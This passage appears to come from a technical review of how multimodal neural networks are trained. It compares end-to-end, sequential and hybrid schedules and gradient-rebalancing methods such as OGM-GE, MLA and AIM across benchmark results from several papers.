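The team used five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples. They trained on four-fifths, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every example had been in a test set. For each schedule, they searched for the learning rate, weight penalty and number of features that gave the lowest loss.

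The search could choose zero to three features for each input. With zero features from the table, the network becomes a picture-only model, so the search tests whether including the table lowers the loss. A network with one or more features from an input may still not use them. Choosing zero means the network doesn't use that input, but it wouldn't prove that the input is uninformative, since the network might have failed to learn from it during training.

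### Scores on four tasks

The labels in the AND and XOR tasks both depend on whether there is a circle and whether x1 > x2. The Multiclass task has four labels, one for each combination of these two conditions. In the Multifeature task, the label is "yes" if there is a circle and x1 > x2, or if there is no triangle and x3 > x4.

The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the five folds. The first row is the best score that any model could reach using only one input.

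| | AND | XOR | Multifeature | Multiclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-input ceiling | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.5 |
| Picture only | 0.607 | 0.502 | 0.655 | 0.485 |
| Table only | 0.693 | 0.552 | 0.674 | 0.453 |
| End-to-end | 0.939 | 0.899 | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Sequential, autoencoder | 0.881 | 0.812 | 0.703 | 0.691 |
| Delayed unfreezing, autoencoder | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.766 | 0.849 |
| Sequential, one-input models | 0.901 | 0.766 | 0.743 | 0.742 |
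| Hybrid, autoencoder | 0.925 | 0.902 | 0.799 | 0.858 |
| Hybrid, one-input models | 0.923 | 0.918 | 0.798 | 0.919 |

On AND, XOR and Multiclass, all six schedules scored above the ceiling, so all six produced networks that use both inputs.

The Multifeature results are less clear. Sequential training with an autoencoder scored 0.703, better than both trained one-input models. But a network could reach that score without using both inputs, because a model that answered "yes" unless the picture had a triangle and no circle would score 0.722 without the table. Sequential training with one-input models scored only 0.02 above this one-input ceiling. Delayed unfreezing scored 0.04 above it, but its standard deviation across the folds was 0.077. Only the end-to-end network and the two networks that the team calls hybrid, all at about 0.80, scored well above the ceiling.

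### Few significant differences

Of the 60 pairwise comparisons between the six schedules (15 per task), only one showed a statistically significant difference. On AND, end-to-end training scored 0.939 and sequential training with an autoencoder scored 0.881. Malafaia and colleagues conclude that the choice of schedule should depend on the problem. For example, a team may already have a good encoder for one modality, or many examples that lack the other modality. Sequential and hybrid training can use those examples, while end-to-end training usually has to discard them.

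These results can't show that the schedules work equally well, because the tests were very strict. Including the one-input models, each task has 28 pairs of models, and the team corrected for the number of comparisons. If they corrected for all 28, then with only five folds a difference had to be more than seven times its standard error to be significant. Even the gap on XOR between 0.918 for hybrid training and 0.766 for sequential training, both with one-input models, wasn't significant. On Multifeature, end-to-end training's lead over the picture-only model wasn't significant either.

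On every task, all four schedules that ended by training the whole network had higher average scores than both schedules that kept an encoder frozen. The four tasks use the same kind of pictures and tables, so they are not independent tests.

The Multiclass results give an idea of how much freezing the encoders can reduce accuracy. A picture-only model can at best narrow the answer to half of the classes and then guess, so its score of 0.485 means that it identified circles correctly about 97% of the time. The table-only model's 0.453 means that it correctly judged whether x1 > x2 about 91% of the time. If their errors were independent, combining the two would give about 0.88. The network with frozen one-input encoders scored only 0.742, perhaps because the few features it received contained these facts in a form that was hard to use. Training the whole network afterwards raised the score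 to 0.919.

### Encoders trained alone on XOR

When the label is the XOR of two facts, one from each input, an encoder trained on a single input can't learn a general rule for predicting the label, because neither fact alone makes either label more likely. The encoder can lower its training loss only by memorising individual examples.

An encoder trained on these labels can still pass on useful information. The network with frozen one-input encoders scored 0.766 on XOR, far above 0.5, so its features must have contained some information about circles and about whether x1 > x2. This is probably because an encoder can preserve traces of a fact without learning it. A pretrained ResNet already responds to shapes, and even a table encoder with random weights produces features that vary with x1 and x2.

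Hybrid training can then strengthen these traces. As in the tensor-fusion example, XOR is −*ct*, where *c* is +1 for a circle, *t* is +1 for x1 > x2, and each is −1 otherwise. Suppose the picture feature is *a* × *c*, the table feature is *b* × *t*, and the fusion part outputs minus their product. If training minimises the squared error, each small step changes the two strengths by amounts proportional to

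*change in a ∝ b(1 − ab)* and *change in b ∝ a(1 − ab)*

If *a* and *b* are both zero, neither ever changes. This is the same kind of saddle point that delays learning in linear networks with late fusion. If both are 0.001, they grow very slowly at first. But if the picture encoder already detects circles, with *a* = 1, the first change in *b* is a thousand times larger. So once the fusion part compares the two features, each encoder receives a useful training signal that it could never get alone.

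In a 2024 study by Malafaia and colleagues, end-to-end training scored 0.495 on an XOR task that used one feature from each input. The tabular encoder gave almost the same output for every row, and the image encoder overfitted. The next table shows their results when training started from an autoencoder.

| Training on the 2024 XOR task | Balanced accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 0.495 | 0.018 |
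| Autoencoder, then train everything | 0.652 | 0.190 |
| Autoencoder, kept frozen | 0.778 | 0.123 |
| Autoencoder, frozen at first and then trained | 0.965 | 0.014 |

In the last row, the team also tuned the epoch at which they unfroze the picture encoder. Freezing it forced the table encoder to start learning from the picture features already available, and unfreezing it then let it adapt to the task. The result is about as good as it could be. When the team trained each encoder directly on the fact it needed to detect, the encoders scored 0.982 and 0.975. Two detectors with those accuracies and independent errors would together score 0.958 on XOR.

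But end-to-end training doesn't always fail on XOR. It reached 0.899 in the 2025 study. Between the two studies, the team changed the table rule, the table encoder, the range of learning rates and the number of features allowed. They didn't test these changes separately, so the reason for the improvement is unknown.

Malafaia and colleagues also tried a three-way XOR in 2024, combining a circle, a triangle and a fact from the table. No training schedule worked, even with a temporarily frozen autoencoder. If the formula above had three strengths, each would change in proportion to the product of the other two, so strengths of 0.001 would start growing at a rate of about one-millionth. Malafaia and colleagues also suspect that a saddle point caused the failure. They doubt that many real problems are this extreme, because each real input usually predicts the label to some degree.

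### Reading the learned features

Limiting the network to a few features per input lets researchers check what each feature means. For pictures, Malafaia and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that most affect a feature. They replaced the table encoder and the fusion part with short formulas, found by evolutionary search and built from arithmetic, comparisons and if-then rules.

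A learned feature may represent the opposite of the condition used in the task. In their XOR network, one picture feature was high when there was a circle, but the table feature was high when x1 was *below* x2. The fusion formula gave "yes" when both features were above their thresholds or both were below. For example, a circle with x1 below x2 makes both features high, so the answer is "yes", as XOR requires. Anyone who assumed that a high table feature meant x1 > x2 would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the opposite of XOR.

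The formulas also show which of a network's features it needs. The AND network had more than one picture feature, but its fusion formula left one out. A heatmap can't show this because it shows where a feature comes from, not what the network does with it. However, the formula only approximates the original fusion part, and two models with similar scores can still disagree on individual cases.

Replacing parts of the network with formulas raised balanced accuracy by 0.035 on XOR, 0.020 on Multifeature and 0.075 on Multiclass. The picture encoder stayed the same, so at least that much of the original error came from the table encoder or the fusion part. A short formula can express x1 > x2 exactly, while a network has to approximate it from 800 training examples.

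On Multifeature, the picture features were harder to interpret because the network had mixed both shapes into two features instead of using one for circles and one for triangles. It could detect a circle, but when there was one, it could not reliably detect whether there was also a triangle. The fusion formula checks for a circle first. If there is one, it compares x1 with x2. Otherwise, it uses whether there is a triangle and whether x3 > x4.

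This rule is wrong in one of 16 cases, when there is a circle, no triangle, x1 < x2 and x3 > x4. With perfect features, its balanced accuracy would be 0.929. The network averaged 0.799, so most of its errors must have come from inaccurate features rather than from the simplified rule.

### A melanoma label that requires the patient's age

The team also used photographs of skin lesions and a table of each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. In the 2024 study, the label was the actual diagnosis, melanoma or not. The photograph-only model scored 0.806, the table-only model 0.627, and the two-input networks between 0.787 and 0.812. The best network's fusion formula used one photograph feature and nothing from the table. That may have been reasonable, since the table could predict melanoma to some degree without adding anything to what the photograph already provided.

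This made the dataset a poor test of multimodal training, so in *Learning Multimodal Explainable AI Models from Medical Images and Tabular Data* (2025), Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues created a new label with four classes. Patients without melanoma are in class 0 if they are 60 or younger and class 1 if they are older. Patients with melanoma are in class 2 or 3 by the same age rule. Because the label is designed to require both inputs, it tests whether a network can learn to use the table when it has to, but not whether age helps doctors diagnose melanoma.

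| Training | Average balanced accuracy | Standard deviation | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0.541 | 0.024 | – |
| Table only | 0.500 | 0.000 | – |
| End-to-end | 0.763 | 0.019 | 0.765 |
| Sequential | 0.656 | 0.060 | 0.736 |
| Hybrid | 0.746 | 0.093 | 0.838 |

The highest score possible with only one input is unknown here. A perfect melanoma detector with no information about age would score 0.5, and the picture-only model scored slightly higher, so the photographs probably contain some clues to age. Sequential training scored 0.656, well above both one-input models, but without a known maximum for one input, this is weaker evidence that the model uses both inputs than a similar lead in the circle tasks.

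End-to-end training scored close to the maximum that the picture encoder allowed. When Malafaia and colleagues trained that encoder to detect melanoma directly, it scored 0.794, and the table gives age exactly, so a network that combined the two perfectly would score about 0.79. The difference between end-to-end and hybrid training is much smaller than the variation across folds, so this experiment doesn't show that either is better. Sequential training did worse, and its best settings used three features per input, although one would have been enough.

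The best hybrid model had learned another reversed feature, "age < 63". The paper prints the model's final formula as 2*I* + *T* − 1, where *I* is the melanoma feature and *T* is the age feature. This gives the wrong class for older patients. The formula 2*I* + 1 − *T* fits the labels.

### When each input predicts the label by itself

Du and colleagues found that sequential training did better than end-to-end training in their experiments. Their end-to-end networks had two encoders and one linear layer. For sequential training, they trained each encoder alone, froze both, and trained a new linear layer. They also averaged the predictions of the one-input models. The table gives accuracies in percent.

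| Dataset | End-to-end | Sequential | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound (video frames and sound) | 49.5 | 51.0 | 46.1 |
| Kinetics-400 (video frames and sound) | 74.3 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| UCF101 (video frames and motion) | 82.3 | 84.4 | 86.8 |

The difference from the circle tasks makes sense because each input in these datasets partly predicts the label, so an encoder trained alone can learn useful features, and freezing it protects those features from competition. In XOR, an encoder trained alone learns nothing about the task.

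On VGGSound, Du and colleagues also tried hybrid training, using several learning rates for the pretrained encoders. Accuracy was between 49.4% and 51.0%, no better than with frozen encoders. At the highest learning rate, the video encoder lost some of what it had learned: a new classifier trained on its features scored 21.9%, compared with 23.2% before joint training. A video encoder trained end-to-end scored 15.6% on the same test, so starting from a trained encoder still prevented most of the neglect of video.

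Du and colleagues argue that a network still needs joint training to learn some features. They distinguish unimodal features, which a network can learn from one input, from paired features, which have one part in each input. The product of a paired feature's two parts has the same sign as the label, as −*ct* does in XOR. In one artificial dataset, the label depended on whether two hidden lists of numbers pointed in similar or opposite directions. One-input models scored about 51%, and a joint network scored 92%.

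They also mixed the two kinds of feature in a three-class dataset. Either input was enough to recognise the first class, but telling the other two apart required both. A one-input model identified the first class perfectly but performed close to chance on the other two. Freezing an encoder at that point could leave out information needed only for the harder classes, even though the encoder appears to have learned something useful.

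The evidence for paired features is weaker in real data. In ten classes of Kinetics-400, average accuracy was 1% with sound alone, 46.1% with video frames alone, and 54.7% with the joint network, more than the other two combined. Du and colleagues take this as a sign of paired features. But they picked these classes because the joint network did well on them, and each has only about 50 test clips. The joint network also ends in a linear layer, so it can't represent a product like −*ct*. Its advantage may come from encoders that learned to complement each other.

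A model can also learn an interaction between the two inputs from features that were not trained jointly. A model using Malafaia's frozen autoencoder features scored 0.812 on XOR, although the autoencoder was trained without labels or tabular data.

To combine the advantages of both schedules, Du and colleagues first train one-input models to use as teachers. They then train a new network jointly, with a penalty if its features differ from those of the teachers. This raised accuracy to 53.5% on VGGSound and 76.8% on Kinetics-400, higher than any schedule in the table above. On VGGSound, the new network's video encoder reached 24.4%, compared with 23.2% for one trained alone.

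They recommend this method if a linear layer on frozen encoders beats averaged predictions, and averaging if it doesn't. On XOR, the linear layer and averaging would both score about 0.5 because they only add up evidence from each input. Following the rule would then mean choosing averaging, which can't solve the task.

### How long to train each encoder first

Hybrid training also requires choosing when to start joint training. Tang and colleagues tested different starting points on CREMA-D, the clips of actors expressing six emotions. They saved a sound encoder and a video encoder at five points during separate training, then started joint training from each of the 25 combinations. The table gives the final accuracies in percent.

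| Epochs of sound training | 1 video epoch | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 | 76.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| 25 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 76.9 |

The amount of training can't explain all the results in the table. With 200 epochs of video training, training the sound encoder for 25 epochs instead of 5 lowered the final network's accuracy from 83.0% to 76.9%. More training overall could still explain part of the rise from 60.1% to 81.3% in the second row.

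Tang and colleagues' theory predicts four outcomes. Training the modality that is already ahead makes the imbalance worse. Training the weaker one too little leaves the imbalance in place, while training it too much reverses it. With the right amount, the model can keep learning from both. The grid supports the first two predictions, since the model learns faster from sound here and extra sound training mostly hurts. It doesn't clearly show a reversal, because with 5 epochs of sound training, accuracy was practically the same after 150 and 200 epochs of video training.

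Small differences in the grid mean little because the test set has only 744 clips, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Picking the best of 25 results also somewhat overstates accuracy. The paper's text gives the best result as 83.7%, but the highest number in its table is 83.1%. The joint stage used a separate loss for each encoder in addition to the shared one, so the results may not carry over to joint training with only a shared loss.

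For each starting point, the team also used partial information decomposition to estimate how much information was unique to each input. For example, after 20 epochs of sound training and 50 of video training, the sound had 1.23 bits of unique information and the video had none. The more unequal these amounts were before joint training, the lower the final accuracy tended to be (rank correlation −0.81). This fits the theory, but the encoders' training times affect both the imbalance and the accuracy, so the correlation doesn't prove that the imbalance lowered accuracy.

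The result helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that pretraining didn't close the gap between joint and one-input networks on Kinetics. But a single pretraining schedule is only one setting in a grid like this one, and some settings are over 25 percentage points better than others.

### Staged training on surgical feedback

*Deep Multimodal Fusion for Surgical Feedback Classification* (Kocielnik, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compared joint and hybrid training with the same total number of epochs. The dataset contained 3,912 remarks that experienced surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations. For each remark, networks received a transcript, a sound recording and a video from the surgeon's point of view, and predicted whether the remark belonged to each of five categories, such as praise, advice on technique, or feedback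 with a visual aid.

In joint training, the team trained all three encoders together for 20 epochs. In what the team calls staged training, each encoder trained alone for the first 10 epochs, and then the whole network trained together. Both methods used large pretrained encoders. The team hoped staging would prevent the text, usually the most informative input, from suppressing the other two.

They tested two designs. The "ensemble" design reduces each input to two numbers and combines them with a linear layer. The "feature" design keeps 256 numbers per input and adds more layers. The table gives the average improvement over the best single input, as a percentage of that input's score. The score measures how well a network ranks positive cases above negative ones.

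| Transcripts | Design | Joint training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Ensemble | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Written by people | Feature | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Automatic | Ensemble | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Automatic | Feature | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Staged training scored higher than joint training in 19 of 20 comparisons across the five categories, two designs and two kinds of transcript. The exception was the ensemble design for visual aids with automatic transcripts, where joint training scored 76.5 and staged training 74.0. Kocielnik and colleagues tested only whether each network beat the best single input, not whether staged training beat joint training. Each result is an average of three runs, and some of the differences are small. Still, 19 out of 20 is hard to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share data.

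The ensemble's final layer can only add up evidence from the three inputs, so the gain from staging must come from encoders that produce better evidence rather than from a better way of combining it. Staging also helped more with human transcripts, when text was at its strongest. Both facts fit the idea that staging reduces the dominance of text. But the team didn't shuffle or remove inputs from the trained networks, so the improved accuracy doesn't show whether the networks relied less on text.

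### The modality trained first

*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* reports a more direct test of whether training order decides which modality becomes primary. The experiments trained small two-layer transformers on artificial data. Each problem is a list of eight labelled examples followed by one without a label, and every example has two inputs. The main tests use classes that never occurred in training, so the network can't rely on memory. It has to find a matching example in the list and copy its label.

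In the main experiments, the network first trained on input 1 alone, with 8,192 classes. So many classes are hard to memorise, which encourages the network to look for a match in the list. A second phase of training added input 2, for which 256 classes were enough. The network had already learned to copy labels, and attention measurements showed that the second phase mostly improved its ability to find the right match. After both phases, blanking input 1 hurt performance more than blanking input 2.

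The researchers also trained networks on both inputs from the start. Accuracy now depended much more on the number of classes in input 2 than on the number in input 1. In one set of runs, accuracy stayed between 0.56 and 0.59 with 2,048 classes in input 2, however many classes input 1 had. With 8,192 classes in input 2, it was between 0.88 and 0.96. Accuracy did not always rise with the number of classes in input 2, since it was only 0.58 with 16,384 classes in input 2 and 8,192 in input 1.

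The paper attributes this reversal to the order of the list. Input 2 always comes directly before the label, so copying the label that follows a matching item is easier with input 2 than with input 1. Training on input 1 first was enough to overcome this advantage. Swapping the two inputs in the list would test the explanation.

However, the number of classes an input needs during training does not measure how much the network relies on that input. The blanking results come from the network trained on input 1 first. Repeating the blanking on the jointly trained networks would show whether reliance also reversed.

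## Do methods that rebalance the inputs during training work?

Staged training limits competition between encoders by controlling when each one starts to learn. Rebalancing methods keep joint training but adjust it as it runs, usually to help the encoder that is learning more slowly. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 of these methods into four groups by whether they change the training data, the features passing through the network, the loss or the weight updates.

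Most papers that introduce a rebalancing method report higher accuracy than plain joint training. The size of the gain depends heavily on the dataset and on how well the jointly trained baseline was trained.

### Slowing the leading encoder

On-the-fly Gradient Modulation (OGM), by Peng and colleagues, slows whichever encoder is ahead. Their networks add a score from the sound to a score from the video. For each small batch of examples, the method converts each input's scores into probabilities separately. It then adds up the probabilities of the correct labels for each input and divides one total by the other:

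*ρ(sound) = total from the sound / total from the video*

If this ratio is above 1, the method multiplies the sound encoder's gradient by

*k = 1 − tanh(αρ)*

where α is a setting between 0 and 1, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The video encoder's gradient stays the same.

Suppose the correct label gets an average probability of 0.6 from the sound and 0.3 from the video, and α is 0.5. The ratio is 2, tanh(1) is 0.76, and *k* is 0.24, so the sound encoder takes about a quarter of its normal step. The video encoder's step is no larger, but it has more time to learn because the shared error lasts longer.

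In the earlier example where A's values were three times as large as B's, OGM at α = 0.5 would raise the confidence of B's part of the network from 62% to about 74% at the same final loss, which is still well below the 93% from training on B alone.

The value of *k* drops abruptly when one encoder takes the lead. At a ratio of 1.01, it is already 0.53, so a 1% lead cuts the step almost in half. A later version of the formula, in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), uses tanh(ρ − 1), which is close to zero when the inputs are nearly even.

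Shrinking a gradient also shrinks its random variation from batch to batch, and that variation may help networks generalise. Peng and colleagues therefore add random noise to the gradients and call the full method OGM-GE, where GE stands for "generalisation enhancement". On the CREMA-D emotion clips, plain joint training scored 51.7%, shrinking the gradients alone 59.0%, adding noise alone 60.2%, and doing both 61.9%. The noise doesn't favour the slower input, but alone it produced more than four-fifths of the full gain. On VGGSound, noise alone produced 1.2 of the 1.5 points gained.

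*Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents adaptive gradient modulation (AGM), which allows one input to stay ahead and slows that input's training only when its lead is larger than its average lead so far. Suppose the correct label's average log-probability is 0.7 higher for text than for images, and 0.7 is also the average lead so far. AGM then leaves the gradients unchanged, whereas OGM would slow the text encoder. If the lead grows to 1.0, AGM multiplies the text gradient by 0.49 (with its strength setting at 1). AGM estimates each input's contribution by replacing inputs with zeros, so it also works on networks that join the inputs early.

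### Training on one input at a time

*Multimodal Representation Learning by Alternating Unimodal Adaptation* (Zhang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduces MLA, a method that gives the network only one input at each training step. A step on sound updates the sound encoder and a final layer that all inputs share, and the next step does the same for video. This prevents either input from removing the error that the other's encoder needs to learn from.

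A training step on video could overwrite what the shared layer has learned about sound. MLA therefore removes most of each update's component along the previous input's average features. For example, if the average sound features were (1, 0), a video step could change how the layer uses the second feature but would hardly change how it uses the first.

At test time, MLA gives more weight to the input with the more certain prediction. If the sound-based prediction is 90% for one label and 10% for the other, and the video-based prediction is 40% and 60%, MLA weights sound at 59% and video at 41%. This helps only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and Huang, Wu and Yang found that doubtful on CREMA-D.

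These are the accuracies on CREMA-D, in percent:

| Method | Sound only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, concatenated features | 55.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| OGM-GE | 53.8 | 28.1 | 68.1 |
| Separately trained encoders, late fusion | 52.2 | 55.5 | 66.3 |
| MLA | 59.3 | 64.9 | 79.7 |

Late fusion is the most informative baseline here because it also trains each encoder on its own error. When Zhang and colleagues removed both certainty weighting and the protection of the shared layer, the scores were identical to those of late fusion on all five datasets. They apparently used the late-fusion model for that condition, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of alternating. Certainty weighting alone raised the score from 66.3% to 72.8%, so a substantial part of MLA's advantage comes from how it combines predictions after training.

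Like an average of separately trained models, MLA can't learn a general rule for XOR, because no training step includes both inputs. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless also credit the shared layer with capturing interactions between the inputs.

MLA can learn from examples with missing inputs. On emotional conversations recorded as sound, images and text, with each input missing half the time, it scored 63.5%, compared with 56.5% for late fusion.

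### Hiding inputs at random

Modality dropout hides whole inputs in some training steps. *When More Modalities Hurt* (Zafar, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses it to diagnose truck engines. Each of the 885 cases has a technician's written complaint, sensor readings and the truck's stored fault codes, and the network predicts which of five engine components is affected.

In each batch, every input has a 20% chance of being hidden, but the text stays if everything else is hidden. A network that takes text and fault codes therefore trains on both in 64% of batches, on text alone in 20%, and on codes alone in 16%. In the batches with codes alone, the network can't use the text to reduce its error, so it has to learn from the codes.

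Text alone scored 65.3%, text with codes 67.9%, and text with codes and dropout 68.8%. The paper emphasises the total gain of 3.5 points, but adding the codes accounted for 2.6 of them. Dropout added the other 0.9, less than the variation between the five folds of the data. Even the total gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

Zafar and colleagues also report that sensors alone identified 93% of intake and exhaust faults, more than text did. But these are the most common faults, at 367 of the 885 cases, and the sensor model's overall accuracy was 47%, which means it was right on only about one in seven of the other cases. It probably predicted "intake or exhaust" most of the time, so the 93% is weak evidence that sensors are especially good at recognising these faults.

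In the CREMA-D experiments by Peng and colleagues, randomly hiding the sound during training raised accuracy from 51.7% to 54.4%, and randomly hiding the video raised it to 53.3%. If this dropout worked only by restraining the dominant input, sound, then hiding the video should have helped much less. Some of the benefit may come from making it harder for the network to memorise examples. Dropout also prepares a network for missing inputs, and it makes later tests that blank an input easier to interpret, because the network has already seen blank inputs in training.

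### Training the slow parts of each encoder

A method that slows an entire encoder also slows the parts that have not learned much yet. Shen, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *AIM*, try to avoid this by dividing each encoder into blocks. A small additional network selects the poorly trained weights in each block for extra training. The method also puts more emphasis on the depths where the inputs differ most in performance.

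| Dataset | Joint training | OGM-GE | MLA | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (sound and video) | 67.47 | 68.95 | 79.70 | 81.32 |
| Kinetics-Sounds (sound and video) | 65.04 | 67.15 | 71.32 | 72.40 |
| UCF-101 (video frames and motion) | 67.34 | 71.84 | 74.51 | 77.43 |
| CMU-MOSI (sound, video and text) | 76.96 | – | 78.42 | 79.51 |

AIM beat joint training by almost 14 points on CREMA-D but beat MLA by only 1.6. On CMU-MOSI, where the encoders were transformers, AIM beat joint training by 2.6 points. Shen and colleagues note that rebalancing generally helps transformers less.

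### Boosting the slower encoder

*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, from November 2026, speeds up the slower encoder instead. It attaches a simple classifier, called a probe, to each encoder. Every 20 steps, the probes train on half of a batch and predict the labels of the other half, which measures how useful each encoder's features are. The probes' errors don't affect the encoders.

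The method multiplies the gradient of the encoder with the worst probe accuracy by up to 1.5, or 1.75 when combined with OGM-GE. With two inputs, the weaker encoder gets nearly the full boost whether it is 20 points behind or one, although in principle the boost fades as the inputs become balanced. This happens because the formula divides each encoder's lag by the gap between the best and worst encoders plus a tiny constant, and with only two encoders the weaker one's lag equals that gap.

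The comparison of methods covers eight datasets, with five runs each. The last three columns show the percentage-point change from plain joint training.

| Dataset | Joint training | OGM-GE | Boost alone | Boost with OGM-GE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 61.59 | +7.55 | +1.13 | +9.86 |
| AVE (events in video) | 86.54 | +0.42 | +0.87 | +0.69 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 79.05 | −1.80 | +0.12 | −1.72 |
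| CMU-MOSI (sentiment) | 72.42 | +0.26 | −0.53 | +0.18 |
| Twitter15 (sentiment) | 66.60 | −0.27 | +0.25 | −0.01 |
| Sarcasm (text and images) | 82.40 | −0.59 | +0.04 | −0.64 |
| CH-SIMS (sentiment) | 70.42 | +2.05 | −0.62 | +2.01 |
| BraTS (brain tumour scans) | 85.77 | +0.44 | +0.21 | +0.72 |

The BraTS row shows how well the predicted tumour regions overlap the real ones, and the other rows show accuracy. CREMA-D is the only dataset with a large gain. On several others, the changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

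The combination of OGM-GE and the boost did worst on AVE when both encoders started from random weights, losing 4.56 points, while the boost alone gained 0.42. The team attributes the loss to OGM-GE. AVE has only about 4,000 clips and neither encoder was far ahead, so both still needed training and slowing either one hurt performance.

Adding the boost to OGM-GE raised test accuracy on CREMA-D by 2.31 points in the first five runs but by only 1.60 points over 15 runs (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 2.62). The scores are also somewhat inflated because each one is the run's best test accuracy from any epoch.

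### One method, five different gains

Four papers tested OGM-GE on CREMA-D, and one of them used two versions of the video input. The gain ranged from 1.5 to 10.2 points.

| Source | Joint training | OGM-GE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 51.7 | 61.9 | 10.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61.6 | 68.1 | 6.6 |
| Shen and colleagues | 67.5 | 69.0 | 1.5 |
| *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, one video frame | 60.3 | 62.5 | 2.2 |
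| The same, three video frames | 61.6 | 69.1 | 7.6 |

The first and fourth rows are the most comparable because both used one frame per clip. OGM-GE scored almost the same in both, but the later team's plain network scored 8.6 points higher than the original plain network. Much of the original gain therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. The larger gain with three frames suggests that OGM-GE can still help considerably when the neglected video contains more information.

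### A controlled comparison on sentiment

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, from September 2026, tested rebalancing methods under matched conditions. The models classified the sentiment of people speaking in videos, with three classes on CMU-MOSI and seven on CMU-MOSEI. Every method used the same small encoders and concatenated their features. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results over five runs.

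Besides OGM and AGM, the comparison included PMR and ReconBoost. PMR adjusts the loss according to how close each input's features are to those typical of the correct class. ReconBoost trains the encoders in turn to correct each other's errors. The table shows changes from plain joint training in percentage points.

| Method | Sound and video, MOSI | Sound and video, MOSEI | Text and video, MOSI | Text and video, MOSEI |
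|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training (accuracy, %) | 54.93 | 32.55 | 74.35 | 43.99 |
| OGM | −1.63 | +0.12 | +0.69 | +0.16 |
| OGM-GE | −2.45 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
| AGM | −1.20 | +0.16 | +0.26 | +0.16 |
| PMR | −3.41 | −0.11 | +1.16 | +0.30 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.59 | +0.44 | +0.79 |
| Encoders trained first, then everything | −3.47 | 0.00 | +1.37 | +1.23 |

No rebalancing method beat joint training in all four columns. With text and video, every rebalancing method except OGM-GE improved slightly on joint training on both datasets, but hybrid training (last row) improved more. Hybrid training also had the highest accuracy with all three inputs, at 75.7% on MOSI and 44.7% on MOSEI, compared with 74.9% and 44.5% for joint training.

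To try to improve the results, the team also applied OGM for longer, but this made almost no difference because the networks had already stopped improving. Measuring each input's strength on separate examples instead of the training batch made the estimates more stable but didn't consistently raise accuracy.

These experiments used the Adam optimizer, which puts OGM and AGM at a disadvantage. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, so if a method halves every gradient, the divisor soon halves too and the updates return to nearly their original size. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* measured this effect on CMU-MOSI, where multiplying the sound encoder's gradients by an average of 1.48 made its updates only 1.17 times as large.

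Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has no such correction, so the boost did affect the weight updates. Adding the boost to OGM-GE raised accuracy by 1.69 points with SGD but made no difference with Adam. The null results for OGM and AGM may therefore partly reflect the optimizer. But switching to SGD would not necessarily produce a better classifier, since the SGD network, which had not been tuned, reached only 57.6%, compared with 72.6% for Adam.

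### Learning speed and usefulness

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* argues that these methods fail because they use how fast a network fits an input as a measure of how useful that input is. Training loss can fall quickly because an input is informative, because the network is memorising examples, or because it has found a shortcut that won't work on new data. A small gradient is likewise ambiguous, since it may mean that an encoder has finished learning or that another input has removed the error the encoder needs to learn from.

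The loss for a single input also doesn't show what that input adds to another. Suppose text gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and two other inputs have the same training loss and are each right in 70. The first is right only where text is also right, so it can't correct any of text's mistakes. The second is right in all 20 cases that text gets wrong, so it could correct all of them.

The team compares this to work in the 1990s on recognizing speech from sound and lip movements. Researchers found that how well a model explained each input was an unreliable guide to how much weight to give that input. Choosing the weights to reduce recognition errors worked better.

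To test the argument, the team built a task with a fast input and a slow one. When the fast input was informative, OGM-GE slowed it and test accuracy fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. When the fast input was a shortcut that stopped working at test time, OGM-GE also slowed it, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%. The network still reached 100% on the training data in both cases, so slowing the shortcut did not stop the network from learning it.

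This result doesn't hold for every rebalancing method. On Wu and colleagues' digit task, where colour was a similar shortcut, guided rebalancing doubled accuracy by making the slower-learning branch train without help from the other.

Another task required the network to combine the inputs. In each example, a hidden switch determined which input contained the label, and the network could work out the switch's position only by comparing one bit from each input. Networks with one input scored about 50%, a joint network scored 88%, and the same network trained with OGM scored 76%. Neither input was ahead, but OGM still adjusted the training and disrupted the learning needed for the comparison.

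The jump in OGM's original formula could explain much of this loss. Random differences between batches would put first one input and then the other slightly ahead, and each small lead would trigger a large cut. The later formula would make only a very small cut when the inputs were this close.

The team recommends judging an input's usefulness on examples held out from training, but its own results give this limited support. With the encoders frozen, it tried several ways of weighting each input's scores. On MOSI with text and video, accuracy was 80.0% with weights based on training loss, 79.9% with weights chosen on held-out data, and 80.2% with the best fixed weights.

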